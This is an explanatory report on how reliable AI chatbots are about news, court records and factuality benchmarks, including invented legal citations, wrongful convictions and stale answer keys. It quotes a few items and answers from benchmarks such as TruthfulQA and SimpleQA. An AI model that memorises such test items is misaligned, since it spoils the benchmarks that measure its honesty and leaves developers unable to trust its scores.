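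News organizations can lose trust because of errors that AI makes. In a survey quoted in the broadcasters' report, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained about false notifications that carried the BBC's name, as Şimşek recounts in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, a background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy.

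### Why the tests disagree

Newer tests give very different impressions of how well chatbots handle news. For Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, researchers asked six commercial chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day for two weeks in February 2026. They wrote the questions from each day's BBC reporting, 25 for each of six regional services. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%.

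Three months later, the AI evaluation company Forum AI published much worse results. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, the company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and had experts judge the 12,542 answers. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. So more than half of the election answers must have failed only on bias or sources, which are harder to judge objectively than facts.

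| Test | What the chatbots had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, published October 2025 | Answer questions about current affairs | 20% of answers inaccurate |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Respond to false claims in the news | 35% of answers repeated the claim |
| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Pick the right detail from a same-day BBC story | Best three chatbots 94% to 96% correct |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Answer questions about elections | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error |

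Some of the gap between the last two results comes from the number of facts in each answer. A multiple-choice answer contains one fact, while a written answer about an election may contain ten. If a chatbot gets each fact right 95.6% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.956¹⁰, or about 64%, so about 36% of its answers will contain at least one error. Nobody has shown that this explains Forum AI's figure, but a chatbot could get both scores while being equally accurate on each fact in both tests.

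The Stanford researchers also asked only about facts that the BBC had already published, while NewsGuard asked about claims that few reporters had yet debunked. Together, the two tests suggest that chatbots have become good at finding what a newsroom has established but are much less dependable when no newsroom has yet established the facts.

The Stanford results in Hindi fit that reading. Accuracy averaged 79.3% on stories from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% on the other five. The chatbots often fetched English-language pages, such as Wikipedia, instead of local reporting. The Hindi articles existed, but the search tools didn't find them.

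### A model of who pays for reporting

Chatbots depend on continued news reporting. Grok's answers to questions about Germany's 2025 election were mostly accurate and relied heavily on media sources (Reuters Institute, *Grok's responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate*). A reader who gets an answer from Grok may never visit the newspaper that reported it, and the newspaper then earns nothing from that reader.

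Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model mathematically what happens when AI and digital platforms take some of the readers of news. Economists call news a public good, because one person can use it without using it up, and it is hard to stop people from passing it on. Advertising used to pay for it anyway, since reporting attracted readers and readers attracted advertisers.

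Producers in the model choose how much true and how much false information to publish. A false item costs only a fraction θ as much as a true one because it requires no investigation. A share ω of consumers recognize false items without effort and ignore them, while the rest can't tell them from true ones. Producers earn money only when people visit them directly, and people spend a share λ of their news time elsewhere, for example with a chatbot.

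A true item attracts both groups of consumers, while a false one attracts only the second group but is cheaper to make. Producers publish nothing false if

[ωv_I / ((1 − ω)v_U)] × [θ / (1 − θ)] > 1

where v_I and v_U measure how much informed and uninformed consumers value new information. If both groups value it equally, the condition reduces to θ > 1 − ω. Suppose 60% of consumers can spot a falsehood. Lying then doesn't pay as long as a false story costs more than 40% as much as a true one. If AI cuts the cost of a false story to 30%, some producers' output will be false.

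When that condition holds, the amount of true information produced is

I_T = [(1 − λ)(ωv_I + (1 − ω)v_U) / c]^(1/(ε − σ))

Here c is the general cost of producing information, ε (above 1) sets how steeply costs rise with output, and σ (between 0 and 1) sets how strongly people's news time responds to the amount of news. If ε = 2, σ = 0.5 and chatbots raise λ from 20% to 60%, direct visits fall from 80% of news time to 40%, and the output of true information falls by 37%. If AI also halved the cost of reporting, that output would stay the same.

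The share λ appears in the formula for output but not in the condition for honesty. With everything else fixed, losing readers to chatbots therefore reduces reporting but doesn't make lying profitable. Lying becomes profitable when falsehoods get cheaper to produce or consumers get worse at spotting them. A chatbot that helped people recognize false stories would make lying less profitable by raising ω.

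The damage would also take time to appear. In the model, society has a stock of true information that loses value at a steady rate, and new reporting tops it up. If the rate is 0.2 a year and reporting suddenly drops by 37%, the stock shrinks by only about 7% in the first year. Chatbots' accuracy could look fine for quite a while after newsrooms start to close, especially in tests built from stories that surviving newsrooms publish.

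Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave subscriptions and reputation out of their model, though both might protect good journalism. They think subscriptions have well-known limits as a business model. Without reputation, producers in the model face no later consequences for lying. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite field evidence that worry about AI misinformation lowers people's trust in news overall but increases demand for the most trusted sources. An outlet with a strong reputation could therefore do better than the model predicts, though a small local paper may not have one.

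### Lost visits and licensing deals

Evidence already suggests that λ is rising. According to figures Şimşek collects, 24% of people, and 40% of those aged 18 to 24, used AI tools to look for information each week by December 2025. People were nearly twice as likely to follow a link to a source when Google showed no AI Overview. But these summaries may cause only part of the difference, because Google doesn't show them at random. They may appear more often for simple questions, where people wouldn't have clicked a link anyway.

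Media leaders expect publishers' visits from search engines to fall by more than 40% over the next three years, according to the Reuters Institute's yearly report, though people in a struggling industry may overestimate or underestimate the decline. Visits from Facebook had already fallen by 43% over three years and those from X by 46%, so chatbots are not the only cause of lost traffic. American newsrooms lost about a quarter of their jobs between 2008 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Because the industry was already in decline, the AI companies' contribution is difficult to measure.

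Licensing deals are the main counterevidence. By early 2025, OpenAI alone had agreements with at least three dozen news publishers, according to the Reuters Institute. If AI companies paid enough, a publisher could lose readers and still afford its reporters. But Şimşek notes that the deals go mostly to large, well-known publishers with the lawyers to negotiate them, while smaller, local and independent outlets get little. Those outlets are often the only ones covering a town council or regional court, where losing one reporter can end all coverage.

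The way a deal pays publishers can also affect how much they report. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, producers decide how much to report by comparing the cost of one more story with the income from it. A fixed sum for the use of an archive changes neither, so it would raise profits without adding any reporting, unless it kept a newsroom from closing. A payment each time a chatbot uses a new story would give publishers a reason to produce more. Collective bargaining and levies on AI companies, which governments are discussing, could bring money to smaller publishers, but their effect on reporting would also depend on what the payments were for.

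### Publishers that block AI crawlers

A publisher without a deal can try to keep out AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, by listing them as disallowed in a file on its website called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, so some sites also block the crawlers' requests. Companies often run separate crawlers for training and for search, so a publisher can refuse one use of its articles and allow the other.

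Newspapers that sell their reporting have a good reason to block crawlers, but propaganda sites don't, because their owners want to reach as many people and chatbots as possible. Some publish specifically to get their text into chatbots. If both kinds of site act on these incentives, blocking raises the unreliable share of the text available to models. Suppose 90 of every 100 pages about a subject come from reputable sites and 10 from unreliable ones. If 60% of the reputable pages and 10% of the unreliable ones are blocked, 36 reputable pages and 9 unreliable ones remain, so the unreliable share doubles from 10% to 20%.

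When newspapers block crawlers, chatbots' answers about big stories are probably affected less, because other outlets, Wikipedia and government sites repeat the main facts, and developers can filter unreliable sites out of their training text. The effect could be much larger for a story that only one newspaper has investigated. If that newspaper blocks the search crawler, a chatbot may find the rumor but no sign that a reporter has already disproved it.

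A newspaper can license its articles to OpenAI and block other AI companies, so two equally capable chatbots may give different answers about the same event. A tester who compared only the answers would attribute the difference to the models rather than to their access to the articles.

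## Court findings, and invented citations that enter official records

Courts also supply facts that chatbots repeat, but unlike newsrooms and statistical agencies, they create some of those facts. A jury that convicts an innocent man makes it true that he was convicted, though not that he committed the crime. By contrast, the real unemployment rate stays the same if the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the wrong figure. A chatbot that doesn't distinguish between being convicted of a crime and having committed it will eventually make a false statement about someone.

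AI-invented citations began to appear in legal filings in 2023. A few have reached judges' rulings, and others have appeared in government reports, where a later model could treat them as established fact.

### Facts that courts create and facts that they find

*A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (Searle, 1975) sorts the things people do with sentences partly by how words and world come to match. A statement such as "it is raining" is false if it doesn't fit the world. With what Searle called a declaration, the fit also works the other way, because the right person saying the words makes the world match them. "You're fired" ends a job only if the boss says it, since most declarations require the speaker to hold a particular position in an institution.

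A guilty verdict is both a statement and a declaration. It claims that the defendant committed the crime, which people can still dispute, and it makes the defendant legally guilty whether or not the claim is true. Searle explains that an argument over the facts has to end somewhere, so that prison officials know whether to hold the prisoner or release him. He adds that a judge or jury can lie in giving a verdict, but a person can't lie by declaring war.

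In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin separated verdictives, which deliver a finding on evidence, from exercitives, which use a power, such as appointing, sentencing or pardoning. A jury's finding "makes a convicted felon", Austin wrote, but it is still correct or incorrect on the evidence. He listed "quash" and "annul" as exercitives. An appeal court that quashes a conviction therefore removes a legal status, which is not the same as finding the person innocent.

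In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle later gave a general formula for facts that depend on institutions: X counts as Y in context C. In an English criminal trial (C), a jury's answer of "guilty" (X) counts as a conviction (Y), whether or not the defendant committed the crime.

An up-to-date copy of a court's record settles whether a person stands convicted. The record is usually strong evidence of whether the person committed the crime, but it can be wrong.

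### Barry George and the murder of Jill Dando

On 26 April 1999 someone shot the British television presenter Jill Dando dead outside her London home. Police charged Barry George with her murder in May 2000, and in July 2001 a jury convicted him by ten votes to one. His first appeal failed in 2002. Five years later the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the Court of Appeal. The court quashed the conviction on 15 November 2007 (*George v R*, 2007) and ordered a new trial. A second jury acquitted him on 1 August 2008.

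The appeal turned on a single particle of gunshot residue from George's coat pocket, which investigators found about a year after the murder. Expert evidence at the first trial had given jurors the impression that innocent contamination was an unlikely explanation. According to a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, LCCSA's *R v Barry George* (2007), fresh evidence indicated that the particle's value as evidence was neutral, so the jury had been misled. Neutral has a precise meaning in probability:

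odds of guilt after = odds of guilt before × P(particle | he fired the gun) / P(particle | he did not)

If the particle is equally likely whether or not the defendant fired the gun, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a juror considers guilt and innocence equally likely on the other evidence. If the juror believes that firing the gun makes the particle ten times as likely, the odds of guilt become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. With a fraction of 1, the probability stays at 50%, far too low to convict. The example is invented, but it shows why the judges couldn't be certain that a properly informed jury would have found George guilty.

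| Period | His legal status | What a truthful model could say about the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 to July 2001 | Charged | Police accuse him, he denies it, and no court has decided |
| July 2001 to November 2007 | Convicted | A jury found that he did it, and he disputes the finding |
| November 2007 to August 2008 | Charged, awaiting a second trial | The earlier finding no longer stands, and no jury has replaced it |
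| Since August 2008 | Acquitted | A second jury did not find that he did it, and no court finding now supports saying so |

"George is a convicted murderer" became true in July 2001 and false in November 2007, but whether he shot Jill Dando couldn't have changed on either date, because the shooting was already over. If a model had stated in 2005 that George killed Dando, it might have been honest, since most people would take a conviction as good grounds for believing it. But the court could have been wrong about whether he did it. Stating that a jury convicted George of killing Dando would have been safer, because that is true whether or not the jury was right.

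A chatbot that mentions the 2001 verdict today but leaves out the later ones misleads its user, even though its statement is true. A model working from memory could easily do this if its training text covered the first trial more than the second.

An acquittal doesn't establish what happened either. A criminal jury should acquit whenever the prosecution has failed to prove guilt, even if the defendant did it. Sometimes other evidence establishes innocence. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape in Greater Manchester before DNA evidence proved that he wasn't the attacker. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2023, and in April 2026 a jury convicted another man. A model can say plainly that Malkinson didn't do it. In George's case it should report the acquittal without hinting that he was guilty.

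Whether George suffered a "miscarriage of justice" can depend on whether the phrase is used in conversation or in a compensation claim. Many people would use it for any conviction that an appeal court later quashes. But the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that, for compensation claims, the evidence must be so undermined that no conviction could possibly be based on it. The High Court refused George compensation because a reasonable jury at the first trial could have convicted him.

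### The count of invented citations

The best-known case of AI-invented citations in court is *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan punished two lawyers for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" By Searle's formula, ChatGPT's text looked like a precedent but did not count as one because no court had issued it.

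Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about invented content. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on such content. The total rose from 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

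New cases now seem to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that invented citations are not a major problem.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin has apparently found more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

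The database also can't include inventions that nobody noticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes this point and describes several types of error. Some citations refer to no case. Others attach a fictional name to the reference number of a real but unrelated case, or attribute a fictional quotation or ruling to a real case. Software that checks only whether a case exists will catch the first type but miss a made-up quotation from a real judgment.

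Most entries concern a document that a lawyer or a self-represented person filed, and the court's decision exposes the error. These errors burden judges but do little damage to the record as a source of facts. An error in the ruling itself does more damage.

### Rulings that contained invented material

Two US federal judges withdrew faulty orders in July 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit on 30 June, and a defense lawyer pointed out the errors on 22 July. Neals (2025) explained in an October letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that the court had released an early draft by mistake. On 20 July, Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. He replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked him to clarify it. Wingate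 (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order, and that it too had skipped the usual review.

The orders misquoted state law, named people who weren't involved in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Both judges removed the faulty text from the public docket, the court's official list of documents in a case, so that no one would cite it. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had asked them to restore the originals so that the history of each case would be open, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Judge Wingate declined, though his faulty order survives as an exhibit to a later motion.

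Both sides have a point where AI models are concerned. Removing an order makes a crawler less likely to collect it, but copies that others have already made remain, and they carry no warning. Leaving the order in place with a clear notice on every page would probably serve both aims better.

Charlotin's database has a few more serious examples. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in Hannah Payne's murder case. The entry lists two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones, and lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision that relied on four nonexistent cases and a nonexistent scholarly work. India's Supreme Court is looking into an order from a Mumbai tribunal. A lawyer in the case alleged that all but two of the judgments cited in the order were unverifiable, but this was unproven when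 Charlotin recorded it in May.

### Government reports with invented references

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. AI had invented at least six of its 67 sources, according to a letter from a civil rights group quoted by Scroll.in, and several of the journals didn't exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft 16 days after publication. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026). He also called it "a major embarrassment" in Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

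Invented citations have also appeared in other official and semi-official documents. The Trump administration's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, from May 2025, cited studies that don't exist, and the administration blamed formatting errors. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for a Canadian province on a shortage of nurses and doctors. In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Paoli (2025) found that it credited several fake studies to real researchers. Real names make an invented citation harder to spot, because a quick search for the author turns up an expert in the right field.

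In March 2025, the World Bank posted online a report on obesity in South Asia that contained at least 14 fake references. It took the report down for review only after a journalist asked about them, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*.

The invented references were incidental to the argument in most of these documents, but in one the argument may have depended on them. A federal judge found that the US Department of Health and Human Services had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that don't exist. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) points out that the invented citations appeared where the law required evidence and the department had none. A chatbot that summarized the policy accurately would have repeated a claim of scientific support that nobody had established.

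### How an invented citation could become a trusted source

A false citation in an official report could lead to more false citations, much like the citation laundering that Yesilyurt described. If a model invents a study and an official cites it in a report on a government website, a later model could learn the reference in training or find it in a search. Because models tend to favor official sources, the later model may present the study as real, and its users may cite it in new reports.

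Only the early steps of this loop are well documented.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI invention into an official document | Seen repeatedly in courts and governments |
| A trusted database copies the invention as if it were genuine | Seen after *Mata*, for a few days |
| Another official document relies on the copy | Not seen in the *Mata* case |
| A later model presents the invention as real because of the official document | Conjecture |
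| Users of that model put it into new official documents | Conjecture |

Castel's own opinion provides the evidence for the second step. He attached a copy of one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, watermarked as not to be cited. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main subscription databases of American law, imported its full text anyway and turned its citations into links to other fake cases. Within days both companies had removed the text, added disclaimers and begun showing the fake case only as an image, as UNC Law Library recounts.

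The loop then stopped. By June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* between 265 and 289 times, depending on the database, but only one had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to warn about invented cases. This is encouraging, but *Varghese* is the most famous fake case in American law. An obscure invented study cited in a policy report has no watermark, and no librarian is monitoring databases to see whether others cite it.

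How far an error spreads depends on R, the average number of new faulty documents that each faulty document produces. If R is below 1, one faulty document leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) faulty documents in total, counting itself, so an R of 0.5 gives two and an R of 0.9 gives ten. If R is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until someone steps in. Nobody has measured R for official documents. The StateGlobe experiment doesn't provide a figure either, because StateGlobe was an ordinary website.

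Researchers could test the missing steps fairly easily by asking models trained before and after March 2025 whether the studies in the World Bank's 14 fake references exist. If the later models say yes more often, and there is no such rise for other fake references of the same kind, the report is a likely cause. The later models could also say yes less often, because they may have been trained on the articles that exposed the report.

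### Appeals, corrections and penalties

Courts can correct many of these errors in ways that most sources cannot, because each side in a lawsuit has a reason to check the other's citations and can report errors to the judge. The parties spotted the errors in both federal orders, one within three days and the other within about three weeks. A reader who finds a fake reference in a government report has no such procedure and may have to rely on a journalist to pursue it.

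Courts also punish the people responsible. Many self-represented litigants get only a warning, but in April 2026 Alabama's Supreme Court made a lawyer pay $17,200, restricted the lawyer's future filings and referred the matter to the bar. Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in May to require filers to verify the authorities they cite. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach a printout of each cited case.

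By 5 June 2026, the case-law publishers Lexis and Westlaw had also put warnings on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively, that discuss invented citations. Both leave the false citation in the text, since it is part of the record, but try not to link it to anything. A general chatbot often uses free copies of judgments, which may not carry these warnings. The only sign that a case is fake would then be the judge's own words, and a search tool that fetched only the paragraph with the citation could leave those out.

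These safeguards also work much better for citations than for findings of fact. Anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a case exists, but finding out whether a man fired a gun may take new witnesses, new science and a court willing to hear them. An appeal court usually decides whether a conviction is safe and does not retry the whole case. George's conviction survived one appeal and stood for six years. Malkinson's stood for 19 years, during which the official record of who committed the crime was wrong.

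## Factuality tests whose answer keys go out of date

Developers measure a model's accuracy with factuality tests, which compare its answers with a key that people compiled on a particular day from Wikipedia, news sites and official pages. A model's score can therefore fall because the world has changed since that day or because the key was wrong from the start. For example, if a test written in 2020 had taken its answers from court records, a model would have lost a mark for correctly calling Andrew Malkinson innocent, because his conviction still stood.

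### How a test decides what is true

In most factuality tests, the writers collect questions with short answers and record an answer to each, along with a web page that supports it. A person or a second model then compares the tested model's answers with this key. The grader doesn't recheck the facts, so a true answer that contradicts the key counts as an error.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, with 817 questions in 38 categories. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, probably because they were better at imitating what people write. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

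Lin and colleagues counted a claim as true only if it was literally true about the real world, a standard they compare to those of scientific articles and Wikipedia. "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false, even though it is true according to astrology. Each question has a source that supports its answers, sometimes a Wikipedia page. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by giving that answer every time. The researchers therefore also scored whether answers were informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

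### SimpleQA's rule against changing answers

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to television. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), each question needed a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. Writers couldn't ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season might change the answer, but they could ask who her partner is in season 13. They also couldn't just add "as of 2023" to a question, because that would have made the test somewhat contrived.

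A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, or 81%. Many sites copy from Wikipedia, so the second website does not always confirm the answer independently.

The rule against questions whose answers change helps keep the key from going out of date, but it excludes much of what people ask chatbots about, such as the unemployment rate or who holds an office. It also doesn't help when the facts stay the same but the record of them changes. In 2005, "Who shot Jill Dando?" would have satisfied the rule, because the murder was in the past, and court records would have given the answer "Barry George". Two years later the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction.

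SimpleQA's grader, itself a language model, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score combines the share of all questions that the model gets right (C) with the share it gets right among those it attempts (A):

F = 2 × C × A / (C + A)

GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.4 to 35.0, although its answers were less likely to be correct. Claude declined 35% of the questions and answered 28.9% correctly, so it was right on 44.5% of those it attempted. GPT-4o declined only 1% and was right on 38% of its attempts.

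### The tests that developers report in 2026

Google researchers later cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and cleaned up its answer key (Haas, Yona and colleagues, *SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% correctly (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% in April 2026, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the two results are practically a tie.

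Google also reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% on the broader measure from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). This score averages results from four sets of questions, which test whether a model can answer from memory, use search, interpret images and stick to a document it has been given.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported results on AA-Omniscience, a test with questions on 41 topics that models answer without searching the web. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, equivalent to, for example, 75 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 7 refusals out of 100. This scoring discourages guessing, but it makes an outdated key more harmful, because a model that gives the current answer loses a point while one that declines to answer does not.

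AIgazine reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access check the answers. The grader found at least one major error in 5.8% of the answers. Because it looks facts up, it doesn't need a fixed answer key that could go out of date. But it searches the same web as the chatbot, so if both find the same false page, the error counts as a correct answer.

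SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience measure only how well a model answers from memory. When Haas and colleagues let models use search tools, the models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. A score of 70% without search is therefore little help in estimating how often a chatbot with a search tool is wrong.

### How many answers have gone out of date

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked the answer keys of five older tests still in wide use. One of them, SelfAware, still gives China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The researchers used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, whose factual answers can change. In July 2025 they searched the web for the current answers and compared them with the keys. They also put the questions to eight models.

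Their first measure, the Dataset Drift Score, is the share of time-sensitive questions whose key no longer matches the current answer:

drift score = questions where key ≠ current answer / all time-sensitive questions

The drift score, which is the percentage of a test's time-sensitive questions whose answers are out of date, ranged from 24% to 64%. It excludes questions whose answers can't change, which make up at least 80% of every test. Multiplying the drift score by the time-sensitive share gives the proportion of the whole test that is out of date.

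| Test | Year | Time-sensitive share of the test | Drift score | Share of the whole test out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

Older tests don't consistently have higher drift scores. TruthfulQA is five years newer than TriviaQA but has the same score, so the kind of question probably matters as well as age. SelfAware is the newest of the five, but it took many of its questions from older collections, including one from 2016, so their answers were already several years old when it came out.

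The second measure, the Evaluation Misleading Rate, counts the true answers that a key marks wrong:

misleading rate = questions where model = current answer and model ≠ key / all time-sensitive questions

The misleading rate ranged from about 8% to 24% across the eight models and five tests. GPT-4o-mini gave the most current answers on all five tests and also had the highest misleading rate on four of them. Its rate on TruthfulQA was 23%, which is about 37 questions, or 4.5% of the whole test.

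The third measure, the Temporal Alignment Gap, subtracts the score a model gets on the test from the score it deserves:

gap = share of answers that match the current facts − share that match the key

A positive gap means that the key makes the model look worse than it is. The gap was positive in 70% of the comparisons.

### Ten questions with three stale keys

For example, a test with ten time-sensitive questions, three of which have stale keys, has a drift score of 30%. An up-to-date model gets six of the other seven questions right. On the three with stale keys, it gives the current answer to two and an answer to the third that matches neither the current facts nor the key. Its true accuracy is 80%, but it scores 60% because the test marks two true answers wrong. An outdated model gets the same six right but gives the old answer to all three questions with stale keys, so it scores 90%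 although its true accuracy is 60%.

| | Up-to-date model | Outdated model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Score on the test | 60% | 90% |
| Misleading rate | 20% | 0% |
| Temporal alignment gap | +20 points | −30 points |

The test ranks the two models in the wrong order. A developer who used it to decide which model to release would choose the worse one, and using it in training would reward the model for giving outdated answers. If the up-to-date model had stated 80% confidence in each answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but the test would have shown it to be overconfident by 20 points.

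The outdated model has a misleading rate of zero because it never gives a current answer that the key lacks, so a zero rate is not necessarily a good result. The gap is more informative because it also counts false answers that match a stale key.

Old documents can have the same effect as old facts that a model has memorized. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that supports the answer. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 2.7 points without the passages and −12.2 points with them, because it gave the outdated answers that the passages supported. Answering from the passage is correct if the task is to report what it says. But a chatbot that retrieves an old web page can give an outdated answer in the same way when the user wants to know what is true today.

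### How reliable the count is

The BoolQ figure of 64% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. If the key was out of date on 64% of the time-sensitive questions, it was right on only 36%. Jiang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of those questions, so at least 42% of its answers would have been current but marked wrong. Yet the paper gives a misleading rate of 17%. The language model used to check whether answers matched may have been inconsistent, or the 64% may be a mistake. The range for the other four tests, 24% to 37%, is safer to rely on.

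The current answers are also uncertain. The researchers looked first on Wikipedia, which supplied 22% of the answers, and otherwise searched the wider web. When they checked 105 of the answers by hand, 89.5% were accurate. Some keys may look out of date only because the search returned a wrong answer. If 10.5% of the retrieved answers for Natural Questions were wrong, and no wrong answer matched the key, the true drift score would be about 15% instead of 24%.

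Search errors can also hide outdated answer keys, because an old web page may match an old key. The researchers used a model to decide whether a search had found enough information, and told it to accept data that was "not the most recent". This instruction is strange for a study of outdated facts and probably made the drift scores too low. It isn't clear which kind of error was more common.

The eight models were small, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters where developers published the number, and were released between July 2023 and September 2024. Larger and newer models probably know more current facts, which would raise their misleading rates on the same tests.

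The drift score also doesn't show why a key and a search result disagree. The fact may have changed, the key may have been wrong from the start, or reliable sources may have disagreed all along.

### Keys that are wrong, contested or cut off from a good source

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how many of SimpleQA's answers were faulty by having a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of this person's answers as incorrect. The researchers reviewed all 56 and found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 cases and the third person in 13. The other 28 were due to real problems with the test, an error rate of about 3%. Some of those questions were ambiguous, such as asking for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air.

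Lin and colleagues had two outsiders check TruthfulQA. One disagreed with 7% of the test's answers in a sample. The other answered questions from the test, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. The researchers suspect that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes, made partly for lack of time, so the share of wrong answers in the key is probably lower than these figures.

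Test writers can increase the share of wrong keys by selecting difficult questions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and a strong model fails those 30 questions and half of the other 970. If the writers keep only the questions the model failed, 515 remain, and the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to almost 6%. TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified all used models' failures to select at least some of their questions.

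Answers can also be contested without anyone having made a copying error. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. If a test uses one date, a model that learned the other loses marks. While preparing SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues looked for such conflicts in 1,218 of the remaining questions. They dropped 101 that were ambiguous or whose sources supported more than one answer, and another 44 whose sources gave numbers too far from the answer key. Together these were 12% of the questions they checked, though they had already favored difficult questions, which probably raised the share.

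Numerical answers can also be contested when the answer key is too exact. SimpleQA gave the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,578. A model that answered 2,111,532 and named the association that publishes the figures was marked wrong for a difference of 46 visitors. SimpleQA Verified instead accepts any answer from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. With these ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4. The drawback is that a model can now be off by 100,000 visitors and still be marked correct, even though the question asks for the exact number.

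An answer key can also stay correct while its source becomes less reliable. A test from 2024 might ask whether vaccines cause autism, give the answer "no", and link to the CDC's page. The answer is still right, but since November 2025 the page no longer supports it. Someone who updated the key from its source would replace a true answer with a misleading one. No such case has been documented for the tests described here, but the CDC's page and Argentina's inflation rate show how it could happen.

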